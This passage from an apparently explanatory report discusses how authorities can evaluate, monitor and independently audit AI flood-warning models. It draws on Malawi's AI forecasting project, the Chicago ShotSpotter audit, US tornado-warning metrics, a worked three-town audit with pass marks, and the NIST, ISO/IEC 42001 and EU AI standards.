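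In early results, the model was comparable to ECMWF's physics-based and AI models. Mtilatila and Skålin, who lead the Malawian and Norwegian services, concluded that it seemed to forecast normal conditions well but needed to improve on extremes and be evaluated more systematically. Malawi's service has been evaluating it in its own operations since October 2025, according to ECMWF's *Democratizing Weather Forecasting in Least Developed Countries through AI-Based Weather Prediction*. WMO's *Key Takeaways from the Learning Session* (2026) reports that the evaluation was continuing in July 2026, with particular attention to heavy rain and extremes.

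The "successful completion" in MET Norway's headline therefore means the partners built a working model, but the evidence that matters most for warnings is not yet available.

Malawi also needs weather observations to check the forecasts against, because without them an auditor could only compare the AI with other models. A UN-backed fund is spending $3.8 million, more than ten times the cost of the AI project, to repair four weather stations and install the country's first upper-air station in 15 years.

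### Parallel running and the full drill

A year of parallel running will probably include too few floods to test the detection rate. If a river basin has one flood a year on average, there is a 37 per cent chance that a given year has none. The run will still show how often the data arrive late, how many false alarms the new system would have caused, and whether the night shift can keep up. Officers should record what they would have done with each proposed alert, so that the authority learns about their decisions as well as the software.

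A full drill tests everything from the sensors to the public, including the officers' response to planted errors. Some parts can be tested in a scripted tabletop exercise. *Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems* (WMO, 2026) describes a role-playing session on AI in flood management that WMO ran at a workshop in Brussels in December 2025. The scenario was set in Floodmere, an invented river basin with a million people in three provinces, at the start of the wet season. An exercise like this can show that an upstream province doesn't know whom to call downstream, but the authority also has to send test messages through the real equipment to find out whether the siren works.

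### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring depends on somebody recording what happened after each alert. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined the records of 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of the alerts, or 9.1 per cent.

The records gave no outcome for 8,346 alerts. If all of these had produced such evidence, the share would be 26 per cent. The true figure is probably much closer to 9 per cent, partly because the auditors also counted about 8,400 alerts marked as duplicates, and many of the alerts without outcomes may be second alerts for one incident.

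The auditors also tried to link alerts to reports of police stops through a ten-digit event number. In four-fifths of the reports they matched, officers had entered only the last five digits, so the auditors had to reconstruct the rest. A warning system should attach one identifier to each alert automatically and record it in every log.

SoundThinking's reply, *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, objects that the audit examined how the police used the tool rather than how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. Both points are correct, and officers can arrive at a real shooting and find nothing. But the police had responded to some 50,000 alerts without collecting the data that could have shown how many were real.

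Bad definitions can also distort monitoring. The US National Weather Service has three national goals for tornado warnings: a detection rate of at least 72 per cent, an average lead time of at least 13 minutes, and a false alarm ratio of at most 71 per cent. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* that the Service met the false alarm goal in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed the other two goals. One possible reason is that forecasters are too cautious about issuing warnings.

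The service calculates lead time for each minute of a tornado's path and counts every minute without a warning as zero. If half the path had 20 minutes' notice and the other half had none, the average is 10 minutes, although nobody had 10 minutes' notice. Bewley and colleagues found that the definition given to the public was inaccurate. The goals also give all tornadoes equal weight. About 44 of the 1,400 tornadoes a year are severe, so missing all of them would lower the national detection rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

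None of the three goals measures whether warnings reach people or reduce deaths. Bewley and colleagues found that the agency had no official measure of whether warnings reduce deaths. GAO examined whether tsunami alerts reach people and concluded that the agency needed to make sure they reach those at risk in Tribal, rural and remote areas.

An authority will have few floods to count, so it needs a rule for when to act on bad results. If a model's true detection rate is 88 per cent, it will miss two or more of the next three floods only about 4 per cent of the time. Two misses in three floods are therefore a good reason to reduce the system's authority until somebody has investigated, even though three floods would be far too few to justify approving it.

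### Model changes and investigations

After every model change, the auditor should run the old and new versions on the same floods and list each flood where the results differ. A new version that catches 22 floods instead of 21 may still miss one that the old version caught, and the authority needs to know if it does. The supplier must therefore announce every change in advance, including changes to the weather forecasts that feed the model, and keep the old version ready to run.

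An investigation should start with times that nobody can dispute. In its Kerr County review, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General compared the alerts with river gauge readings and reported the Weather Service's estimates of lead time at individual gauges. Scripps News' *NWS gave uneven warnings, faced communication gaps in deadly Texas flood* (2026) reports that one hard-hit community got a timely warning while another just downstream got dangerously short notice, a difference that a county average would have hidden.

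The evidence on staffing is weaker. The local office had vacancies, and its staff told investigators that these did not affect their forecasts or alerts. They may be right, but people seldom admit they were too stretched to do their job. Comparing timed logs from fully and partly staffed nights would be a better test. The inspector general has begun a separate review of staffing.

Authorities should investigate near misses in the same way. Examples include an alert that arrived with two minutes to spare and a frozen gauge that an officer noticed by chance. Near misses happen more often than disasters, and the people involved can still explain what they did. Staff will report them only if they won't get into trouble for it.

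### A worked audit

Suppose three towns in a river basin buy a flood model together. Two are on the main river, which has gauges, and one is on a hill stream without any. The basin had 24 floods from 2002 to 2025. While the auditor watches, the supplier retrains the model with each flood left out in turn and tests it on that flood. The model predicts 21 of the 24 floods, or 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 69 to 96 per cent.

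The towns set the pass marks beforehand. They require stronger evidence for sending alerts automatically than for proposing them to a duty officer.

| Requirement | Measure | Pass mark | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Floods with an alert at least 6 hours ahead | Lower end of the interval at least 60% to propose alerts, 75% to send them | Hindcast of 24 floods | 21 of 24; interval 69 to 96%. Pass for proposing only |
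| False alarms | Alerts without a flood | Upper end of the interval at most 60% | Same hindcast | 14 of 35; interval 26 to 56%. Pass |
| Oversight | Planted errors that officers catch | Lower end of the interval at least 85% | Drills with 60 errors | 58 of 60; interval 89 to 99%. Pass |
| Transparency | Forecasts that the auditor can reconstruct from the logs | All of 30 chosen at random | Logs from parallel running | 27 of 30; three lacked the model version. Fail |
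| Fairness | Detection rate on each river | At least 75% on both | Hindcast, by river | Main river 18 of 19 (95%); hill stream 3 of 5 (60%). Fail |

To send alerts automatically, the model would have had to catch 23 of the 24 floods.

The transparency failure is easy to repair, and the towns should insist on the repair before launch, because nobody can investigate a missed flood without knowing which model version made the forecast. The auditor should then draw another 30 forecasts and try to reconstruct them. Even if all 30 can be reconstructed, about one in ten of the system's forecasts could still be impossible to reconstruct.

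The fairness result is harder to interpret because the hill stream had only five floods. The interval runs from 23 to 88 per cent, so the true rate could be above or below 75 per cent. The auditor can't say that the model is unfair to the hill town, but the supplier hasn't shown that the model meets the minimum either.

The towns also have to compare the model with their existing system, which caught 17 of the same 24 floods, including 2 of the 5 on the hill stream. The new model caught five floods that the existing system missed, and missed one that the existing system caught, so together they caught 22. If the two were equally good, a split of five to one or more uneven would still happen about 22 per cent of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

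Refusing the model would leave all three towns, including the hill town, with a system that did worse on the same floods. Automatic issue would go beyond the evidence, and it isn't necessary with six hours' notice. The towns should therefore approve the model with limits, once the logs are complete:

- On the main river, it may propose alerts, and a duty officer decides.
- On the hill stream, it may prompt an alert, but officers may not use a reassuring forecast from it as a reason to hold one back. Volunteers keep watching the water.
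- The old system keeps running, and an alarm from either one goes to the duty officer.
- The towns install a gauge on the hill stream within a year.
- The approval expires after 12 months, or earlier if the supplier changes the model without a re-test.

Keeping both systems will cause more false alarms than the 14 in the table, so the auditor should count the false alarms from the two combined before launch. If the count exceeds the limit, the towns will have to decide whether catching one extra flood is worth the false alarms.

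### What technical standards add

NIST, the US standards agency, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It groups the work of managing AI risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends testing AI before use and regularly afterwards, and involving assessors who did not build the system. A town could use it as a checklist of things to consider.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and the correction of faults. Unlike the NIST framework, it is designed for certification by an outside body. The certificate covers the organisation's management of AI, so a certified supplier could still sell a model that misses many floods.

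The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards to support the AI Act, on subjects such as risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Once the EU officially lists a standard, a high-risk system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Most flood alerts are not classed as high-risk, so an authority that wants its supplier to follow the standards will have to require this in the contract.

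Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a detection rate for warnings, the number of past floods a test needs, or a limit on how long review may take. The European standards are unlikely to either, because they have to cover AI in many fields. Documents about disasters may not set these numbers either. ITU's *Artificial intelligence for communications* (2025), a technical report on AI in disaster communication, contains no mandatory provisions. The right numbers differ between a flood and an earthquake, so general standards can't sensibly include them. An authority can use the standards to organise the work, but it has to choose the numbers itself.

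A scoring method from a research review gives more concrete help in judging a supplier's evidence. Liu, Chu and Feng (2026), in *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System*, reviewed 198 studies of automated emergency response and found that researchers had done little to verify the algorithms that make decisions. They scored each study from 0 to 2 on five points: whether the results apply elsewhere, whether it reports safety measures such as false alarms and delays, whether it compares the system with an alternative, how varied the test conditions are, and how openly it reports its methods. A study with two zeros got the lowest grade whatever its total. By that rule, a brochure that quotes one accuracy figure without a comparison or a description of the test would get the lowest grade.

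### Who should do the audit

An audit that checks only paperwork can pass a bad system. In New York, an audit of contract compliance alone would have found that the company mostly met its contract. The Comptroller's auditors learned more by checking police records of what officers found at the scene. Every audit should include some evidence that the auditor gathers firsthand, for example by picking 20 past alerts and tracing each one from sensor to phone, disconnecting a gauge during a drill, or visiting the control room at 3 a.m.

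Auditors also need information that the supplier may control. New York's police did not know exactly where ShotSpotter's microphones were, so the auditors had difficulty checking whether the company had put them in the areas with the most shootings. The company kept the locations secret partly because of a 2019 privacy audit, which it had requested from a group at New York University's law school. The group recommended that the company not share the locations, which may have been good for privacy but made the later audit harder. A contract can protect privacy and still allow an audit by giving the auditor confidential access to such information.

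The evaluation of US tornado warnings is a better example of independence. The Commerce Department's inspector general, not the Weather Service, hired a research institute to do it. The institute alone was responsible for the conclusions, and the report includes the agency's response. A town can copy this on a small scale by choosing and paying the auditor itself, storing the model's outputs on its own computers, and giving the auditor the right to publish without the supplier's consent.

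Many countries don't have enough specialists for these audits. In Malawi, the Norwegian service has the skills, but it developed the model, so it can't also be the independent auditor. Neighbouring countries could share a team that audits a common model once, leaving each country to check its own thresholds, languages, staffing and phone coverage. Suppose a full audit takes 100 specialist days, 70 of them on the model itself. Ten countries working separately would need 1,000 days, but with a shared team they would need 70 + 10 × 30, or 370. WMO's comparisons of global models could cover part of the shared work.

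A mistake by a shared team would affect all ten countries at once, and a model that passes tests on the region's large rivers may still fail on one country's steep streams. Each country should therefore test the model on its own floods, however few it has, and keep the right to refuse a system that the shared team has approved.
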